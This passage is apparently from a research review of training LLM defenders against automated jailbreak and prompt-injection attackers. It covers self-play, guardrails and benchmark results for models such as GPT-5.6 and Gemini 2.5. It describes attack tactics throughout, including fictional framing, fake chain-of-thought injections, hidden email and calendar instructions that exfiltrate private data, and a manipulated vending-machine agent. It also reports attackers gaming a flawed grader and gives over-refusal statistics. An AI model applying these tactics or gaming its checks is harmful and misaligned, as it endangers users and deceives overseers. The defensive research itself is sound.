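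The researchers accept that their defender responds to framing rather than intent, but argue that this drawback is acceptable because most jailbreaks people use in practice involve pretending. It might be acceptable for a bank's help desk, but a tool for writing novels could not work this way. The paper gives XSTest results only for this defender and not for the PAIR-trained one, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference in transfer comes from a difference in over-refusal.

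Over-refusal explains much less of self-play's advantage. On Qwen2.5 14B without added fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' self-play defender answered 95.5% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 2.8 points less than the defender trained on a fixed set. Its attack success rate was 24 points lower. On XSTest, the self-play defender answered slightly more harmless prompts, 97.1% against 96.8%.

The same method can give very different results with another base model. Liu and colleagues normally let each player reason privately before writing. When they removed that step, the Qwen defender still answered 94.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, but a Llama 3.1 8B defender answered only 52.8%. With the full method, which includes private reasoning and added fine-tuning, the Llama defender answered 93.6%.

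After AdvGame training, the Llama defender answered 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, while the Qwen defender answered 94.4%. On XSTest, however, the same Llama defender answered 88.0% of prompts, up from 84.4%. Testing on a single set of harmless prompts can therefore miss over-refusal, depending on which surface features the defender has learned to avoid.

### Transfer without extra refusals

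The best evidence that a defender can resist new attack methods without refusing more often comes from multi-turn conversations. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 conversations produced by five attack methods, including Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. The training data also contained ordinary conversations and harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Before each reply, the defender lists any signs of manipulation, argues for both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse.

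They then tested it on Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, two multi-turn methods they had left out of training. The table compares it with STAIR, another defender that reasons about safety before replying. PHTest is a second collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Defender | Foot-in-the-Door ASR | AMA ASR | PHTest answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 80.8% | 48.3% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
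| STAIR | 24.2% | 20.0% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| Miah and colleagues | 20.0% | 19.2% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

Attacks succeed about equally often against the two trained defenders, but STAIR refuses more than half of the harmless PHTest prompts. Miah and colleagues' defender answers about as many of these prompts as the untrained model does, so over-refusal of harmless prompts of this kind can't explain its resistance to attacks.

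The defense worked less well against attack methods that were not used in training. Average ASR fell by 84% against the five training methods, from 79.0% to 12.5%, and by 70% against the two held-out methods, from 64.6% to 19.6%. Foot-in-the-Door was also not entirely new to the defender. It uses gradually escalating requests, much as Crescendo does, and gradual escalation is one of the 11 signs of manipulation that the defender learned to detect.

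AutoDAN-Turbo differs more from the training attacker because it sends single messages and discovers its own tactics. Its attack success rate within three attempts fell from 67.5% to 11.7%. Within ten attempts, it still succeeded on 38.3% of the goals, down from 90.8%.

The same training on Qwen3 8B gave similar results, with ASR falling from 89.9% to 15.0% for Foot-in-the-Door and from 31.7% to 19.2% for AMA. The transfer is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to Llama. But Miah and colleagues didn't train a version on fewer attack methods, so they can't say how much the variety of methods contributed. The training procedure clearly contributed. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the Llama defender's ASR was 35.0% against Foot-in-the-Door and 29.2% against AMA, and reinforcement learning then lowered both.

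*CoDeL* (2026) reports good results against adaptive prompt-injection attackers. It trained an attacker and a defender together on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without further training of the defender, attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, two benchmarks that adapt their injections to the defense. Both are built on AgentDojo, so the defender faced new attackers in a familiar setting.

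Protection can disappear when the attack arrives by another route. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker that talks directly to an AI agent and tries to make it misuse its tools. A version of Llama 3.1 8B hardened against prompt injection gave in 39.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the original model. The researchers ran the hardened model without the separate channel for untrusted text that its defense relies on, so the result describes what happens when a developer deploys it like an ordinary model.

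### One base model and automated judges

*CHASE* compared its two sources of attacks on a single base model, and the Llama and Qwen results from other studies show how much the choice of base model can matter. A repeat on Qwen could produce a different amount of over-refusal, and possibly a different gap between the two defenders. The paper also gives only one score, without error bars, for each combination of defender, attack and request collection. The gaps of 0.2 or more against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP are large, but the small differences on translated prompts could easily be chance.

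Different teams can get different results for the same defender. Liu and colleagues found that self-play lowered PAIR's attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 39%. The AdvGame researchers tested the Qwen defender that Liu and colleagues had released and measured a drop from 45.0% to 37.2%, a relative reduction of 17%. Both tests used an adaptive PAIR, so the difference probably comes from details of the setup, such as the attacker's language model or the judge.

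Another problem with *CHASE* is that it used parts of the StrongREJECT scorer in both training and testing. In training, those parts helped set the attacker's reward and determined which of the defender's responses counted as refusals worth learning from. Three of the paper's authors rated 100 examples to check a different judge, which scored whether an answer met the original request. Its scores correlated well with their average rating (0.84). But that judge didn't produce the test results, and the researchers acknowledge that all their evaluations rely on language models instead of human labels.

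Liu and colleagues did more to rule out the possibility that the defender had merely learned to fool its judge. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored it with the original judge, WildGuard. The retrained model did better than the WildGuard-trained defender on eight of 11 results, and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. A third judge scored the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming.

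These checks make it likely that self-play improves on the untrained model, unless the judges all miss the same things. They are weaker evidence on whether self-play beats training on a fixed set of attacks, because none of them included a defender trained on that set.

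## Matrices of attackers and defenders saved during joint training

When an attacker and a defender train together, the attack success rate (ASR) between them can stay level either because neither is learning or because both are improving at the same pace. To tell which is happening, researchers save a checkpoint of each model after every round and test every saved defender against every saved attacker.

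### Progress, forgetting and cycling

The rows and columns of a checkpoint matrix follow the order of training. The table shows two invented examples, with ASR in percent. In both, defender 1 trained against attacker 1, defender 2 against attacker 2, and so on.

| Defender | Progress: attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Forgetting: attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
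| 1 | **10** | 40 | 55 | **10** | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 8 | **10** | 40 | 45 | **10** | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | **10** | 60 | 45 | **10** |

In both examples, each defender holds its own training attacker to 10%, so a developer who tracked only the latest pair could not tell the examples apart. In the first example, later defenders do better in every column. In the second, resistance to attacker 1 disappears as training continues. If training then starts to cycle, later rows begin to look like earlier ones.

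All the attackers in such a matrix come from one training run, so low attack success rates show that the defender still resists earlier attacks from that run, but not that it resists other attack methods.

### FORK, a guardrail that learns written rules

FORK, built by Man and colleagues, is a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. When it rejects an action, it sends the agent a message, which an attacker may also be able to read. Suppose a user asks an agent to raise a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, and an attacker has added a new account number to the notice. If the guardrail blocks the payment without giving a reason, the agent may abandon the rent increase. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in two records, the attacker can forge a second record. A safer message is that the user asked to change the amount, not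 the recipient.

FORK learns without changing any model's weights. The guardrail is a language model with a fixed prompt and a library of written rules, some for deciding what to block and some for wording the messages. One rule is to keep rejecting an action that comes back in a different form. After each round, another language model reads the records of successful attacks and wrongly blocked tasks and revises the library. The attacker has its own library, which grows in the same way.

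Training used 65 pairs of goals, one harmful and one harmless, set in the same simulated environment. The attacker got five attempts at each harmful goal and could read every rejection message. A program checked the environment's state to see whether the harm had taken effect, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment.

### How FORK chooses opponents

Training only against the latest opponent risks forgetting, so FORK keeps every checkpoint and uses the matrix to decide which ones to train against. Let M(i, j) be the ASR of attacker j against guardrail i, y a set of probabilities for choosing among the guardrails, and x a set for choosing among the attackers. The average ASR is then

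yᵀMx = Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ M(i, j) xⱼ,

and FORK chooses

x\* = arg max over x of (min over y of yᵀMx),

y\* = arg min over y of (max over x of yᵀMx).

x\* is the mixture of attackers that keeps ASR highest against the guardrails' best response, and y\* is the mixture of guardrails that keeps it lowest against the attackers' best response. Man and colleagues took this approach from policy-space response oracles.

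Suppose guardrail 1 has an ASR of 20% against attacker 1 and 60% against attacker 2, while guardrail 2 has 50% and 30%. The formula gives each attacker a probability of one half, and gives guardrail 1 a probability of one third and guardrail 2 two thirds. With the attackers mixed this way, the ASR is 40% against either guardrail, and with the guardrails mixed this way, it is 40% for either attacker. A guardrail in training would therefore face both attackers equally often, even if attacker 2 were newer.

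An attacker that does worse than another against every guardrail would otherwise get a probability of zero, so FORK adds the same small probability to every checkpoint.

### What FORK's matrix shows

Training began with guardrail D0 and then produced attacker A1, guardrail D2, attacker A3 and so on up to D8. Man and colleagues tested all five guardrails against all four attackers. Without a guardrail, the attackers' mean success rate was 96.9%.

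| Guardrail | Mean ASR | Against the attacker trained just before it | Against the attacker trained just after it | Strongest attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| D0 | 51.0% | – | – | A5 |
| D2 | 36.5% | 35.9% (A1) | 37.5% (A3) | A5 |
| D4 | 32.7% | 31.2% (A3) | 35.9% (A5) | A5 |
| D6 | 32.7–37.5% | 37.5% (A5) | 39.1% (A7) | A3 |
| D8 | 32.7–37.5% | – | – | A7 |

The first two guardrail updates brought clear progress, but the last two brought none. Over-refusal doesn't explain the early gains. With no attacker present, the agent completed 81.5% to 85.6% of the harmless tasks under every guardrail, and its completion rate under D4 matched its rate with no guardrail.

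The row for D6 hints at forgetting, because this later guardrail seems less resistant than D4 to an older attacker, A3. A3 succeeded 31.2% of the time against D4. It was the strongest attacker against D6, so its success rate there must have been at least 39.1%, the figure for A7. But each training pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so this increase could come from just five pairs. The gains that new attackers made over their predecessors are even smaller, at one to three pairs each.

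No attacker was strongest against every guardrail, which is a reason to keep old attackers. The cells are noisy, so the exact ranking could easily change in a second run. The matrix also covers only the 65 pairs used in training, so low ASRs may partly reflect rules that fit those scenarios. Man and colleagues deployed D4 because it had the lowest mean and worst-case ASR in the matrix, then tested it on other scenarios.

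### FORK against a different attacker

Man and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the attacker in training and a different model, GLM-5, in the main test, which had 474 new scenarios in which a legitimate user has given the agent a task. Averaged over three agents, the attack success rate fell from 78.4% without a guardrail to 14.1% with FORK. On MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark whose environments and tasks were absent from training, the rate fell from 70.6% to 9.1%. The attacks in MT-AgentRisk are replayed, so that result is better evidence about unfamiliar environments than about unfamiliar adaptive attackers.

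These drops combine the effects of the learned rules and of having a guardrail at all. The main results also come from running the rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the matrix used Qwen3-32B. The next table separates these effects, using the same agent as in training. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task under attack.

| Guardrail | Model running it | ASR | User's task completed |
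|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| No learned rules, fixed message | Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| No learned rules, explains rejections (D0) | Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Learned rules (D4) | Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| No learned rules, fixed message | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.8% | 64.0% |
| Learned rules (D4) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.1% | 86.1% |

Most of the protection came from the original prompt. Adding the learned rules to D0 lowered ASR by 8.2 points, compared with 18.3 points in the matrix. The rules clearly looked more effective in the matrix, but the two tests use different scenarios as well as different attackers, so the difference doesn't measure the transfer gap alone.

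A guardrail with no learned rules and a fixed rejection message resisted attacks about as well as the trained one. Training instead let the guardrail explain its rejections without helping the attacker, so the agent could finish many more of its users' tasks. This benefit carried over to the new attacker and to a different guardrail model.

### MAGIC's attacker loses its advantage against its partner

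In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender as separate models, alternating between them every 15 steps. Both started from Qwen2.5 7B. They first trained the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a harmful request, because the original model often refused to write attacks.

The researchers then tested the trained attacker and the untrained Qwen model against five defenders. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the defenders' responses.

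| Defender | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| Trained partner | 10.5% | **9.0%** |

Training made the attacker stronger against all four outside models, by 7 to 21 points. Against the defender it trained with, it did no better than the untrained attacker, and the 1.5-point difference in the last row is small enough to be chance. That defender had improved along with the attacker, so a developer who watched only the training pair might wrongly conclude that the attacker had learned nothing.

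The table also gives some evidence of transfer. Compared with the original Qwen model, the trained defender cut ASR by 84% against its partner and by 72% against the untrained attacker. But the untrained attacker is weak and closely related to the trained one, which makes it an easy test. Other attack methods, run directly against the defender on HarmBench requests, were harder to resist:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Trained defender | Relative reduction |
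|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 74% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% | 49% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 44% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 43% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 27% |

Wen and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved defenders on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early, the defender adapted quickly, and the results then stabilized, which the researchers call an equilibrium. Stable results don't rule out better attackers, and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than half of its goals.

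Their safety theorem has a similar gap. It guarantees that every response will be safe, whereas the theorem from Liu and colleagues limits only the average reward for each prompt. This guarantee is stronger because it uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. But training corrects the defender only on prompts the attacker sends, so the definition assumes the generalization that a developer would want to test.

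### Joint training reduced over-refusal more than attacks

Wen and colleagues compared the full method with simpler ways of training the same defender. In one, the defender saw only plain harmful requests. In another, it faced the attacker that had practiced rewriting, but that attacker was not updated while the defender trained.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered |
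|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Joint training | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The jointly trained defender had the highest ASR of the three trained defenders, but it kept answering harmless requests. The defender trained on plain requests answered nearly all of XSTest but refused half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which look like attacks. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. In this experiment, training against an attacker that kept learning made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not more resistant to attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, self-play lowered ASR well below the level reached by training on a fixed set.

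### How attackers lose variety

During joint training, the attacker often settles on a few attacks that work and repeats them with small variations, so the defender doesn't face the changing range of attacks that joint training is meant to provide.

The cause probably lies in how the reward works. In each update, Bullwinkel and colleagues compare several attacks on the same goal. If attack i earns reward rᵢ, its weight in the update is

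Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed and success is all that counts. Each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the four successes present the request as fiction, training pushes the attacker toward fiction. The next group contains more fiction and fewer alternatives, so other tactics have less chance to prove themselves. Nothing in the reward favors an attack for being different.

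The defender then gets little practice with anything but fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, because they expect further training to overfit the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

They also tried two remedies on a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The first, an entropy bonus, rewards the attacker for less predictable word choices. They applied it to the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. The second, OPEFO, rebalances the training updates so that randomness stays constant overall. In the table, self-BLEU measures how much wording the attacks share, and embedding distance measures how much they differ in meaning.

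| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed little. The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered attack success by about ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. In the samples the researchers read, the attacker without a remedy almost always asked for help with a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also mentioned screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but it still hid each request inside a fictional or professional scenario.

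Both remedies act on individual word choices, but an attacker can keep rewording the same plan. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, describes other recent methods that also rely on surface differences in the text to counter repetition. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead. He et al. used a similar reward for unfamiliar tactics, but it did not make their best defender stronger.

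### A defender that keeps learning only delays the narrowing

Two studies from November 2026 measured the loss of variety over time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen2.5 14B attacker together with a Phi-4-mini defender in three separate runs. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. The measure of variety is

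ADR(u) = Σ d(g, u) / Σ d(g, 0),

where d(g, u) is the average embedding distance between the attacks for goal g after u updates, and the sums run over the goals. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original variety.

After 24 attacker updates, the values in the three runs were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical and fictional framings grew from 14.4% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. Some of the apparent loss comes from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the values were 0.68 to 0.72.

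These runs had no frozen defender for comparison. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added one, along with a run in which the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

| Training | Variety after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint training | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Joint training, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 |

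The attacker narrowed its range of attacks much sooner against a frozen defender than against one that kept learning, but by the end it had narrowed about as much against both. Defender updates plausibly cause the delay by making some successful attacks stop working, so the attacker has to keep searching for others for a while.

Each row comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs can be large. The first two setups were identical until after the second attacker update, but their variety differed by 0.16 at that point. The delay is still fairly credible because the three earlier joint runs had values of 0.70 to 0.76 after 12 updates, all well above the frozen run's 0.496.

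The records also fit the explanation based on reward. In the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates. In the new runs, an attack that resembled a previous success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work, whether or not the defender had just been updated. By the end of joint training, 83–88% of attacks began with the same four words. But Tava didn't change the reward, so the cause remains unproven.

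The defender in these experiments learned slowly. Each of its updates took only about 12 steps, and 57–65% of attacks still succeeded against it near the end of joint training. A defender with more training might push the attacker to keep exploring. Neither study tested the defender against other attack methods, so they show that attackers narrow their range of attacks, but not how much resistance the defender loses as a result. The main evidence that this narrowing weakens defenders is still that Bullwinkel and colleagues' defenders were weak against older human-written jailbreaks.

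### Training against all earlier attackers

Population training keeps using attackers saved earlier in training as opponents. ARLAS, a 2025 system that Man and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning to train an AI agent against every earlier checkpoint of its attacker. Old attackers should keep the defender from forgetting how to resist earlier attacks. They can also restore some variety, because an attacker saved before the narrowing still uses tactics that later ones have dropped. In two of Tava's three joint runs, variety rose above its starting level in the early updates before it fell.

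In FORK, Man and colleagues trained one version of the guardrail against opponents chosen from all the attacker's checkpoints and another against only the latest. ASR against GLM-5 was 31.1% for the first and 36.2% for the second, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks with either. The difference favors using old opponents, but it is only about 1.7 times its standard error if the 474 scenarios are independent, and each version was trained only once. A third version, trained only against the initial attacker, had an ASR of 35.8%, so continuing to train the attacker brought almost no benefit when the guardrail faced only the latest checkpoint.

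Models saved from one training run can still share a weakness, as the Go experiments showed. For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training. This would expose the defender to other styles of attack even if the attacker it trains with keeps to a narrow range.

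## Production models trained against automated attackers

The joint training runs described so far mostly used small open models. OpenAI has applied the same approach to the models behind its products. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to write prompt injections and then used in training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind recent GPT-5 models, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

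### How GPT-Red learned to attack

Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as a web search or a coding job. The training software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a web page, email or file. It also gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a goal such as leaking private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red can usually see the user's latest message and the content it will alter. It can't change protected files or the way the defender's tools work.

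GPT-Red then drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and sees the result, which often includes the probabilities the defender gave to each word. It can revise the attack several times before submitting a final version. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than the same number of independent attempts, especially with many attempts.

Only the final attack counts toward the reward. If that attack breaks the rules, the software rejects it. Otherwise, the software inserts it into the defender's task and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task, so abandoning every suspicious task is a poor strategy. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

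A program often judges whether a direct injection succeeded, and some attackers learned to exploit that program. In one example, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Some measured successes therefore result from flaws in the grading.

GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside its training environments. After practicing in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and got the agent to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

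According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training GPT-Red against other models and then used it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was therefore trained against a fixed attacker, although a much stronger one than the fixed attackers in earlier experiments.

### A varied population of defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Tava's attackers did. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding more defenders, including some highly resistant to different types of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against the next, which pushes the attacker toward attacks that exploit each defender's particular weakness. In the final run, the defenders were past OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

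To test whether GPT-Red tailored its attacks to particular models, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and they conclude that the attacker had learned different strategies for different models. Failed transfer is only partial evidence of this, because an attack can also fail on a new model over a detail of wording. Either way, a model that resists attacks written for other models may still be vulnerable to one written for it.

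Another experiment tested attackers saved during self-play against defenders saved during the same run. Later attackers were better against nearly every saved defender, so the attacker kept its old skills as it gained new ones. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it was training with and did worse against held-out defenders. It was also more likely to repeat a single strategy.

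This checkpoint matrix is good evidence that self-play produces a generally stronger attacker. It is weaker evidence about defenders, because attack success can rise across a whole row whether or not the defenders in later rows are better.

### Frozen and trained attackers compared

Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model on direct injections from three kinds of attacker to find out which produces the best defender. The first was a prompted language model with fixed parameters. The second also had fixed parameters but could query the defender and refine its attacks. The third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the third improved fastest and ended with the highest average resistance on held-out tests.

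This comparison changes almost nothing but the training attacker, and its result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play beats a fixed set of attacks. However, the tests favor the self-play defender. Of the six sets of direct injections described, four came from attackers trained in a similar way, and a fifth included attacks from earlier self-play runs. Only TensorTrust, collected from an online game, consists of attacks written by people. The self-play defender's higher average could therefore partly reflect familiarity with the style of trained attackers.

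### How GPT-5.6 did on unseen attacks

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against several kinds of indirect injection it had not been trained on. The table shows their defense scores converted to attack success rate (ASR).

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Could the attacker adapt? | ASR |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks | The individual attacks | No | 11% to just under 50% across the first three tests |
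| One dataset from each domain | The tasks and scenarios | No | |
| Agentic coding | The whole domain | No | |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh | The scenarios | Yes | Under 4% |
| Stored human attacks | The attackers and scenarios | No | 0% |

For the first test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against another model. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands.

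GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on each of these tests, and 89% on its best. The researchers made the tests hard by selecting attacks that had worked before. Grading errors also keep any model from scoring 100% on some tests. The results show that resistance can extend from weaker attacks to stronger ones and from familiar tasks to new ones, but not that it extends to a different attacker, because GPT-Red wrote the attacks used in both training and testing.

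In the next test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks and refined them against each model. The scenarios came from a public competition held in late 2025 and were not part of GPT-Red's training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These figures come from an August update to the model's system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model.

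The adaptive attacker probably did so much worse than a stored set of its own attacks mainly because of how OpenAI counts. The stored attacks had already succeeded, whereas the 3.77% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including early drafts that it later improved. The average also doesn't show how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually broke. OpenAI did count scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers.

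If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and extra attempts help less than this calculation suggests, though they still help a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for an Anthropic model released in 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

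GPT-5.6 also resisted every stored human attack from the 2025 competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error. People wrote these attacks months before GPT-5.6 existed and aimed them at other models. Attacks can lose their effect when replayed on a different model, as the test with nine defenders showed, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist people who can adapt their attacks to it.

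Results for direct injections improved even more. One technique, which Wallace and colleagues call fake chain of thought, imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. But a trained attacker also wrote the fake chain-of-thought attacks, so both results come from attackers related to the one used in training.

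### GPT-Red had practiced on the older models

The setup of OpenAI's comparisons between GPT-5.6 and earlier models favors GPT-5.6 in two ways. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which should make it better at resisting them. GPT-Red had also trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but never against GPT-5.6, so it had practice at breaking only the older models.

However, the older models also had some related training. OpenAI began using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or with GPT-5.3, according to the company's post. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 therefore doesn't measure the whole effect of training against automated attackers.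 Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 avoids this problem, but the two models differ in many other ways.

A cleaner test would compare GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Another would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, hardened programs did well against earlier attackers but lost to new attackers trained against the hardened programs. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during OpenAI's tests, but its parameters stayed fixed, so it had less opportunity to adapt than the new Go attackers did.

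The gains also seem to have been specific to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers that pursue a jailbreak over several turns and adjust their strategy to the model's answers. OpenAI was still revising this test and calls its results directional. Sol improved more clearly on a set of known prompt injections delivered through search results and function calls, resisting 91.0% compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. This fits the training, since GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks and conversations of several turns, and the attacks it wrote for GPT-5.6 were prompt injections.

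Over-refusal is less likely to explain the results on prompt injection, because the defender's reward depended on finishing the user's task. OpenAI also says it tested for over-refusal and found no loss of normal capabilities, though its post gives no figures.

### Gemini on a tool left out of training

Google published a clearer test of transfer between tools a year earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks delivered through some tools and tested it on attacks delivered through others. The attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar event and tries to make the model send out a piece of the user's private data, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the data or the earlier conversation, so a good attack has to work across many conversations.

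The researchers found attacks with a version of TAP and two other methods, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to comply. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make compliance more likely. Another model rewrote the successful attacks into thousands of new ones for training. The researchers paired each attack with a safe response, fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs and added reinforcement learning.

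The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The researchers then ran all three methods directly against the trained model. The table shows the ASR of each method's best attack for stealing a passport number.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
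| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Resistance appeared to transfer fully between tools on average, but not against an attacker who can choose a method. The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points with both the email and calendar tools, yet TAP's best attack worked 53.6% of the time through email and 94.6% of the time through the calendar. It was also no harder to find, taking 2,160 queries to the model compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0.

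TAP was one of the methods used to create the training data, yet it was nearly as effective as before training when delivered through a new tool. The experiment didn't test an attack method left out of training, which might have been even more effective.

The 0% for Beam Search may be too optimistic. Shi and colleagues separately tested eight other defenses, using both attacks optimized against each defended model and attacks carried over from the undefended one. The carried-over attacks did better in eight of 24 cases. They suspect that a defended model can remain vulnerable while giving a search method little useful feedback.

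Shi and colleagues also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from the defensive training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. They point out that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's resistance. GPT-5.6's perfect score on stored human attacks may overstate its resistance for the same reason.

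Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in capability as well as safety training. The researchers suggest that its greater capability made attacks in ordinary language more effective, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, comparing the two models understates how much the safety training helped.

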